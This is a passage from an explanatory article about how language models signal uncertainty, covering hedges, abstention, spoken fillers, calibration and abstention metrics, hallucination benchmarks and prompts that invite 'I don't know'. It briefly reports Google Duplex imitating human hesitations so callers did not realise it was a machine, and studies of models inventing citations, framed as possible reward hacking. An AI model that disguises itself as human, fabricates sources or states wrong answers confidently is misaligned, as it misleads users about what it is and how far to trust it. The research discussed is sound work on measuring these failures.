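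Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The rest saw icons for sources, or nothing extra.

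The signs made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Percentages did not reliably widen this gap compared with vaguer signs, even though an answer that is 85% likely to be right deserves a much higher rating than one that is 30% likely. Participants were no better at spotting errors for themselves. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one of the wrong answers told them to water a snake plant every day.

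This is a hard test for any cue, because the researchers assigned confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, and nobody saw enough answers to learn whether to believe the cues. Someone who uses the same model every day might learn to read its percentages. The experiment does suggest that trust falls further when a confident cue turns out to be wrong. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence, compared with 0.41 if they had seen low confidence.

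Numbers can also mislead. People round them, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, so "65%" can suggest a precision that neither a person nor a model has. Models are also bad at stating percentages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reports that, in multiple-choice tests, the percentages models stated were worse calibrated than their hedges, and both were worse than the probabilities the models assigned internally to each option. A developer who wants to show users a number would probably do better to calculate it from those internal probabilities than to have the model state one.

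The cue has to appear without the user asking for it, whatever its form. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

### The same hedge in another language

Translating a hedge can change its effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Everyone saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. With each question they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in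 French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same when the researchers asked it to include an expression of certainty. In Japanese, 59% of those expressions were weak. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, who relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. This may be because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese, which gives readers little reason to treat it as a warning.

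Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording. This gives 66.34% × 11.26%, or about 7.5%, in English and 78.91% × 14.85%, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong confident answers equally often, and the error rates come from academic multiple-choice questions rather than the geography quiz. GPT-4o is also an old model. The comparison between languages is more useful than either figure alone.

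Terranova and colleagues instead asked how confident the AI itself seemed to be. They showed 80 answers with varied wording to ten native speakers of each of seven languages. For each answer, participants gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI might have meant. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi, with the other languages in between. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest claims.

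Real disagreement is probably wider than this. The researchers removed anyone who set the minimum for a very certain phrase below 40%, or the maximum for a very doubtful one above 60%. This rule was meant to exclude careless participants, but it would also exclude careful ones who read hedges unusually. It removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and two of the ten Chinese speakers.

Japanese speakers relied more on strong claims in one of the two studies and saw less certainty in them in the other. These findings can both be true, because people can think a speaker is only fairly sure and still decide to act on the claim. A developer should therefore test a cue in each language by watching what people do after reading it, as well as asking what they think it means.

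### Saying "I don't know" and asking for more

"I don't know" is harder to misread than "possible", but when a model says it instead of answering, readers lose the answers that would have been right. In speech, listeners can also judge from the delay before "I don't know" how close the speaker came to an answer. Text lacks that delay, so readers can't tell whether the model has never come across the topic or couldn't decide between two dates. A few more words can make the difference clear, as in "I don't know the year, but it was in the 1870s".

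Abstention can still mislead if the user can't tell why the model abstained. "There is no reliable information on this" implies that nobody knows, which is false if the model just hasn't learned the fact. "I can't help with that" sounds like a policy refusal. In both cases the user may give up on a question that a quick search would have answered.

Asking for clarification works well when the user has the missing information. For the earlier question about a dog's prednisone, the model should ask what the dog weighs. The user then has to send another message, and the request implies that the model will know the answer once it has the weight. If the model is also unsure of the dose per kilogram, asking only for the weight hides that doubt.

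An answer that follows a clarifying question may be more persuasive than it should be. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar observes that chatbot answers seem tailored because they respond to a person's exact question. If a model asked for a dog's weight and then gave the wrong dose for a 12-kilogram dog, its answer would seem even more tailored. So a model should ask for clarification when the user's reply would make it much more likely to be right, and should mention any doubt that would remain.

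### Copying human habits

Ulmer and colleagues argue that a model should express doubt the way people do, a principle they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They reason that the chat format already leads people to treat a model as a conversational partner. People will therefore interpret "probably" by the conventions they use with one another, and a model that ignores those conventions will mislead them. A good human speaker uses the same phrase for similar levels of confidence, considers what the listener knows and can explain a doubt. Vague words are also useful because they avoid suggesting an exact probability when nobody has one.

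Six commercial models, all now old, did badly on the first of these when Ulmer and colleagues tested them. The researchers asked each model the same 250 trivia questions in several role-plays, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. In a neutral setting, most models either gave no sign of confidence or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty. How well their wording matched their accuracy also changed drastically from one role to another.

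Human speakers have motives for hedging, such as deference to a monarch, so people read motives into any hedge. This is the difficulty with the proposal. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 people used chatbots with different styles. Confident answers generally raised their trust, though one participant lost trust at once when the chatbot was too assertive. Others found the chatbot more honest and humble when it said it wasn't sure.

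Calling a chatbot humble is a judgement about its character. A user who makes that judgement may trust the chatbot's unhedged answers more, assuming it would have mentioned any doubt. That assumption is false if the model hedges in the wrong places. Ulmer and colleagues also cite research showing that speakers who turn out to be wrong lose less credibility if they hedged than if they sounded confident. A company could therefore benefit from a model that hedges constantly, even if the hedges didn't help users decide which answers to check.

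Ulmer and colleagues consider it unavoidable that people will treat models as human, and they say they want only to reduce the resulting harm, not to make models seem more human. Their case is convincing for consistent wording and for giving reasons, since "I'm unsure because my sources disagree" is more informative than "I might be mistaken." It is much weaker for politeness and deference, which make human hedges harder to interpret, and developers can leave these out while copying the more useful habits.

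### "Um" in a synthetic voice

Speech offers cues that text lacks, and companies have already added some of them for reasons other than showing doubt. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of realising they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and Google promised that the system would identify itself.

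Google's engineers gave several explanations for the hesitations. Duplex said "hmm" or "uh" where it joined pieces of sound that did not fit together well, and to fill time while it was still processing. It sometimes waited before replying to a complicated sentence because an instant reply felt unnatural. When it had to respond before fully analysing what the other person said, it worked from a rougher guess and usually sounded more hesitant.

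That last practice comes close to an honest cue, because the system hesitated when it was more likely to have misunderstood the other person. But the hesitation did not indicate whether a fact was right, and the person on the phone could not tell this "uh" from one that covered a join in the audio.

In later systems, pauses and fillers had even less to do with doubt. Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts, writes and revises a script before it adds pauses and verbal tics, as Steven Johnson of the NotebookLM team explained in 2024. These additions are meant to make the hosts bearable to listen to. OpenAI promoted a 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice partly on its more realistic pauses. Even so, Language Log's *AI Spontaneities?* (2026) argues that AI still can't talk the way people do in spontaneous conversation, with fillers, repeated words and false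 starts. According to the post, developers could probably train systems to do so, but the underlying mechanisms would be very different from those in people.

An "um" that a developer adds to make speech sound natural is a false signal, because listeners have learned from other people that it marks difficulty. Suppose a voice assistant says "um" before a random fifth of its answers, and 90% of its answers are right whether or not they start with "um". Listeners who respond as they would to a person will doubt the answers with an "um" for no reason and trust the rest too much. Over time they may learn to ignore the "um", which would make it useless as a warning.

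Now suppose the assistant says "um" just as often, but only before the 20% of its answers it is least sure of. If 60% of those are right and overall accuracy stays at 90%, the other answers must be right 97.5% of the time. The assistant sounds equally natural in both cases, but the "um" now separates answers that need checking from answers that mostly don't. For this to work, the system would need to estimate its confidence before it began to speak, and it would have to stop using fillers for anything else.

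Silence also has to be used carefully. Listeners doubt an answer that comes late, so a slow internet connection could make a good answer seem unreliable. A spoken "I'm not sure about this" avoids that confusion, though it is less elegant than a well-placed "um".

### A dose the model is 60% sure of

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, allows most of these forms. The February 2025 version says the model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does. It asks for particular care when a mistake could do serious harm, but warns that too much hedging can also be harmful. The model should normally state its uncertainty in everyday language and give numbers only if the user asks or they would clearly help. The document also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer,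 a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Ranking these outcomes isn't enough to decide what the model should do when it doesn't know which one it will get. Suppose someone with a new prescription asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol, and the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. In Warren and colleagues' materials, the correct answer was 100 mg twice a day and the wrong one was 500 mg twice a day. How the model should respond depends on how many people would act on its answer and how much harm a wrong one would do.

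*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* supplies some rough figures. Without hedges, people accepted 79% of right turns and 59% of wrong ones, and a hedge took about 25 points off the acceptance of wrong ones. Assume that the same rates apply here and that a hedge takes 25 points off right answers too, because a model that is 60% sure can't aim its hedges only at its mistakes. Each right answer that someone acts on earns one point, and each wrong one loses the penalty at the head of the column. Answers that people ignore score zero. For 100 such questions, the results are:

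| Reply | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 47.4 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 0.2 | −165.0 |
| Hedged answer | 32.4 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 5.2 | −90.0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain answer scores best if the penalty for a mistake is less than 1.5 points, abstention scores best if it is more than about 2.4, and hedging scores best only in the narrow range between. These acceptance rates come from a different task, and people may well be more cautious about medicine. Warren and colleagues did find more scepticism towards the medical answers. But halving every acceptance rate would halve all the scores and leave their order the same.

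A starting dose five times too high could cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure, so the penalty for a wrong answer should be high and the model should not give the patient a number. "Possibly 100 mg" would not be safe enough, since some users never check. "I'm 60% confident" might make some readers think the model had already verified the dose. Asking for the patient's age wouldn't help either, because the uncertainty is about the drug's standard dose.

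The reply should also tell the patient what to do next, because people often fail to get the right answer from a chatbot that can give it. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots alone could reach the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time. A suitable reply would be: "I'm not sure enough of the starting dose to give you a number. Follow the label on your prescription, and ask a pharmacist before taking any if the label isn't clear."

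A nurse who is about to look up the drug in a reference book would probably catch a wrong suggestion, so the model could say, "I think it's 100 mg twice a day, but there's a good chance I'm wrong, so go by the reference book."

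## Measuring whether a model's wording marks its errors

To tell whether training a model to show doubt has helped, a developer needs to measure beforehand how well the model's existing cues match its mistakes. The measurement uses questions with known answers, which the developer keeps out of the training data. The model answers them with its settings fixed. Graders record whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention, and separately whether it contained a cue such as a hedge.

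### Scoring a model that can decline

Suppose a model faces N questions, gives R right answers and W wrong ones, and abstains on the rest. Then:

coverage = (R + W) / N

selective risk = W / (R + W)

utility = (R − L × W) / N

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Utility is the average score per question when a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns nothing.

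The table gives results for three made-up models on the same 100 questions. All three know the same things and would get 65 right if they answered everything.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility, L = 1 | Utility, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 35% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Sometimes abstains | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
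| Usually abstains | 19 | 1 | 80 | 20% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The model that usually abstains has by far the lowest selective risk, but it withholds 46 answers that would have been right. Selective risk therefore means little without coverage. Utility combines the two, but the models' ranking changes with L, so the developer should choose L before seeing the results. A hundred questions is also too few to detect a modest improvement. When 20 of 80 answers are wrong, the model's true selective risk could plausibly be from about 17% to 35%.

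None of these numbers shows whether a model's hedges fall on its wrong answers. AUROC does. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the wrong one shows more doubt) + ½ × P(both show equal doubt)

If the only cue is a hedge, which is either there or not, this becomes:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

Suppose the model that sometimes abstains hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 12 of its 60 right ones (20%). The difference between the two rates is 0.4, so its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. A model that hedges all of its answers or none of them scores 0.5.

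AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would score a perfect 1, although hardly any reader would act on the difference. Developers who want to show users a percentage therefore also have to check calibration.

### Five models and a missing detail

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took these measurements for five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one vague. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", to which the sensible reply is to ask which chief. They didn't ask the models how sure they were, so any hedges were ones an ordinary user would see.

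The models attempted 1,169 answers across both forms. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were wrong considerably more often than unhedged ones, so a hedge does carry some information. A reader who checked only the 200 hedged answers would catch 128 errors, compared with about 89 from checking 200 answers at random. But that reader would miss the other 390 of the 518 wrong answers, or 75.3%, because they had no hedge.

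The AUROC was only 0.56, partly because the models seldom hedged. Even if all 200 hedges had fallen on wrong answers, the AUROC by the formula above would have been only about 0.69, because 318 wrong answers would have remained unmarked. So these models would need to hedge more of their wrong answers as well as fewer of their right ones. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%.

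The vague questions are a harder test. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of them, so coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. Selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. With a one-point penalty for errors, utility fell from 0.21 to −0.03, so the models would have scored slightly better by never answering.

To answer "Of which tribe was this chief?", a model has to assume which chief is meant. But only 27 of the 471 answers to vague questions named the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for the missing detail was the only cue that reliably depended on whether a detail was missing, and the models did this a third of the time.

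Several choices in the study could have affected the hedging rate. Sadi and colleagues ran three of the models at their lowest reasoning setting and turned reasoning off in the other two, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length. They also told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges. The graders did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the 75.3% contained mild doubt. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Leaving those out lowers selective risk to 34.1% on complete questions and 48.8% on vague ones, but the pattern stays much the same.

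The study's two graders agreed closely on which answers were right, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so their agreement did not reveal the mistake. Sadi and colleagues found it after the scoring and, with help from an AI system, relabelled 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them replies to vague questions. They published every change. The relabelling followed the study's own rules, and without it the scoring would have penalized models for asking the right question. A developer can avoid this mistake by giving requests for clarification their own category from the start.

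Hedges are also difficult to grade. The two graders agreed only moderately on them at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

### How often the leading models guess

Sadi and colleagues tested no commercial models. For those, the most useful current figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks models hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as:

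wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Right answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, and a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The latest figures for several leading models are:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
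| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | October 28, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October 28, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% | November 17, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% | November 17, 2026 |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

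A model can have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable answered about 12% of questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which for Fable is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Argon got about 48% right and 2% wrong. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so it is more useful unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Fable is the better choice for trivia, but Argon may be better for drug doses.

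Capability alone doesn't explain the spread in hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the firm's overall index of ability, but their hallucination rates were 15% and 51%. Even a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8% on the current version of the test. This suggests that developers can choose, within wide limits, how readily a model guesses, and that they have chosen differently. Outside tests can't show which training decisions caused the difference, or whether developers made them with guessing in mind.

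A model's rate also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between September and October, but Artificial Analysis also changed the test over that period. It removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected others, so the two figures do not show that Argon improved.

Developers have more reason to care about these rates than they used to. Most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, but the latest overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

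Companies also publish their own rates, which can look very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure necessarily conflicts with Artificial Analysis's 50%. If a model answers 98 questions correctly and two incorrectly, 2% of its answers are false, but its rate under Artificial Analysis's formula is 100%. Anyone comparing such figures needs to know which questions were asked and what the number of errors was divided by.

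The Artificial Analysis test has no category for hedged answers. The answers "1874" and "possibly 1874, but please check" both fail if the year was 1875. The test measures abstention, so it can't replace a count of hedges like the one Sadi and colleagues made.

### The same question on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots in conditions closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Among other things, the staff assessed whether each chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether its answers stayed the same.

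Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

If a model gives a user in Scotland the rule for England, "This is the rule in England, and Scotland's may differ" is a better warning than "I might be wrong", because the user learns what to check. Counting hedges would not distinguish the two. Graders should therefore also record whether an answer states the place and date it applies to, when those matter.

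Twenty-two questions about one country can't give a general error rate. Full Fact has also described individual AI mistakes, which show how specific a false answer can be. In one, the chatbot Grok identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

A model's answer may change from day to day because the model is unsure, because the company has updated it, or because a web search returned different pages.

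### Finding doubt that the model does not express

Researchers have three main ways to look for doubt that a model's wording doesn't show. The simplest is to show the model its own answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. This works with any chatbot and takes only one extra prompt, but the reply is also generated text and may be as overconfident as the original answer.

Another way is to measure how often repeated answers to the same question agree, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with base models. This needs no access to the model's internals, but 50 attempts take about 50 times as much computation as one. It also fails on popular myths, which a model may repeat every time.

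With access to the internals, researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen option is a direct measure of confidence. A probe uses more of the model's internal activity. It is a small program that takes the numbers inside the model just before it answers and estimates the chance that the answer will be right. A common form is:

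estimated chance = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, w gives each a weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers set w and b using questions whose outcomes they know. A probe may learn only that questions about certain subjects, such as minor award winners, are hard, so researchers should also test it on other subjects. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

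### Whether confidence affects abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do use their confidence. They turned factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave 1,000 of them to several models. The most detailed results are for GPT-4o, now an old model. When it had to choose an option, it got 63.7% right. The probability it gave to its choice had an AUROC of 0.90, far above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for hedges in other models.

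They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, more often where its earlier confidence had been low. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the other things they measured, such as question difficulty.

GPT-4o nevertheless used this signal rather badly. It gave 34 fewer right answers per 100 questions but only 23 fewer wrong ones, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to just 69.1%. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those where its confidence was highest, at least 80% of its answers would have been right, assuming the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions. The prompt may have contributed, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of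 them had one.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in Sadi and colleagues' study. They took 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

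This shows that researchers can adjust something inside the model that controls abstention, but it is less certain that this is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and the probability it gave to abstaining. The difference they added may therefore include a general tendency to abstain, which would affect abstention regardless of the model's confidence in its answer. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they define those shifts using the same gap. A cleaner test would derive the difference from questions asked without an option to abstain, then check whether adding it still changed how often the model abstained.

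In a separate step, they also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities. Internal activity just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure. A developer who tries only one method may therefore underestimate what the model could express.

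The findings apply to models that abstain reasonably often. Kumaran and colleagues excluded one model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The low rate alone can't show whether the model had no internal signal of doubt or had one that didn't affect whether it abstained.

### Missing doubt and unspoken doubt

A model's wording can fail to mark its errors because its internal confidence doesn't match how often it is right, or because its words don't match that confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva examined the match between words and confidence in 2024. Sadi and colleagues cite their work and a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues as evidence that words and confidence agree only moderately. If a model answers 1874 in 30 of 50 attempts, "It was 1874" is more decisive than its confidence warrants. "It was probably 1874" roughly matches its confidence, even if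 the date is wrong.

Sadi and colleagues' data can't show whether the models had no doubt about their unhedged errors or had doubt they didn't express. The service used to run the models returned no probabilities, and the researchers never ran the repeated questions they had planned. Gemma 3 27B left 80.9% of its wrong answers unhedged in that study, but in Kumaran and colleagues' tests its confidence helped predict when it would abstain. It probably had some doubt that it did not express, though choosing among four options, as it did in Kumaran and colleagues' tests, differs from composing an answer.

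A developer can check this by calculating AUROC for the hedges and for an internal measure on the same questions. If the hedges score 0.56 and agreement between repeated answers scores 0.85, the model has a useful signal that its wording leaves out. Changing the prompt or training the model on replies with better-placed hedges could bring that signal into the text. If every internal measure also scores close to 0.5, there is little signal for training to bring out. The model could still learn to hedge on whole subjects where it often fails, but its hedges wouldn't show a reader which of two answers about minor award winners to check. For that, it would need better knowledge, a search tool or a separate program that checks its answers.

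Most models will probably have a useful signal for some errors and none for others. A model that has learned a false date from many web pages may give that date in all 50 attempts, rate it "Almost certain" and show nothing unusual in its internal activity. Training it to express its confidence would make that answer sound even more certain.

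## Asking for doubt in the prompt

If a model's answers leave out its uncertainty, the easiest way to bring it out is to ask for it in the prompt. A developer can add a line or two of instructions to every question without retraining the model, and can measure the effect the same day.

The simplest instruction tells the model it may say "I don't know". A developer can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, or tell it to match its wording to its confidence, as MetaFaith, a prompting method from 2025, does. Matching wording to confidence cannot help with errors the model is confident about. The prompt can also state a scoring rule, such as a loss of three points for each wrong answer, and let the model decide when to risk an answer.

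### Permission to say "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of permitting models to admit they don't know an answer. It used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. When the prompt only asked for an answer, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B each answered at least 96% of the questions. When the prompt also told the models to say so if they truly didn't know, Gemini answered 70%, GPT-5-mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

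Whether this helps depends on which answers the model withholds. The prompt also told models to add their best guess whenever they said "I don't know", and the researchers graded those guesses. GPT-5-mini withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. If we treat each abstention as a cue that the answer would be wrong, GPT-5-mini's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.53), or about 0.67. Llama's is 0.50, because it declined to answer almost every question.

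Permission to admit uncertainty can also reduce invented sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. One version of the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The table gives the share of replies with at least one invented citation.

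| Source the question called for | Question alone | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Real but obscure | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| None exists | 55.0% | 13.9% |

Part of the drop in invented citations came from citing less, since the share of replies with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. But among the replies that cited anything, the share with an invented source also fell, from roughly half without the instruction to roughly a third with it. An AI judge with web search classified most of the citations. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of those the judge had labeled invented were real, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the rates.

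By contrast, asking post-trained checkpoints for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of replies with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long, detailed answer raised it only to about 45%. A developer who asks for references to expose weak answers may therefore make those answers look better supported.

### Stating what a mistake costs

Permission leaves open how unsure a model should be before it declines. A scoring rule settles this through the L/(1 + L) threshold from earlier, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold follows from the average score. If the chance of being right is p and a right answer earns 1 point, answering earns on average:

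p − L × (1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying out gives p + Lp − L > 0, so p × (1 + L) > L, and therefore:

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. If L is 3, t is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it would earn 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

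A prompt can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a scoring rule of this kind alongside test questions, and used the no-penalty version in their main experiment because it is simpler to understand.

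To follow the rule, a model has to treat abstaining as a possible reply, estimate its chance of being right, and compare the estimate with the threshold. Failure at any of these steps can lead to a poor score.

### Four leading models under a stated rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. They stated confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% in the prompt, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose.

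Telling the models the scoring rule also raised their scores. When the researchers applied a one-point penalty without telling the models, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question and GPT-5 scored 0.05. When the prompt stated the equivalent rule, Grok 4 scored 0.22 and GPT-5 scored 0.18. The other two models improved less.

The models had become more cautious, but not cautious enough for penalties of 3 and 9 points. At both penalties, all four scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

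A simple consistency check caught some of the remaining errors. The researchers had each model answer twice and compare its answers, and they counted a disagreement as an abstention. At a one-point penalty, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also improved every model's score at the higher penalties. Disagreement between a model's answers therefore contained information about its errors that the model did not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

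Instructions can also remove useful abstentions. Telling GPT-5-mini never to abstain cut its abstention rate on SimpleQA from 63.2% to 1.5%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

### Wording against risk

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined the steps separately. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

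| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model that weighed the risk would abstain more as the threshold rose, because raising it from 50% to 90% is equivalent to raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 9. The extra line leaves the penalty unchanged. It could justify some increase in abstention by making clear that "I abstain" is an acceptable reply, but the threshold should then have started to matter, and it didn't. Even a line that invited the models to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention.

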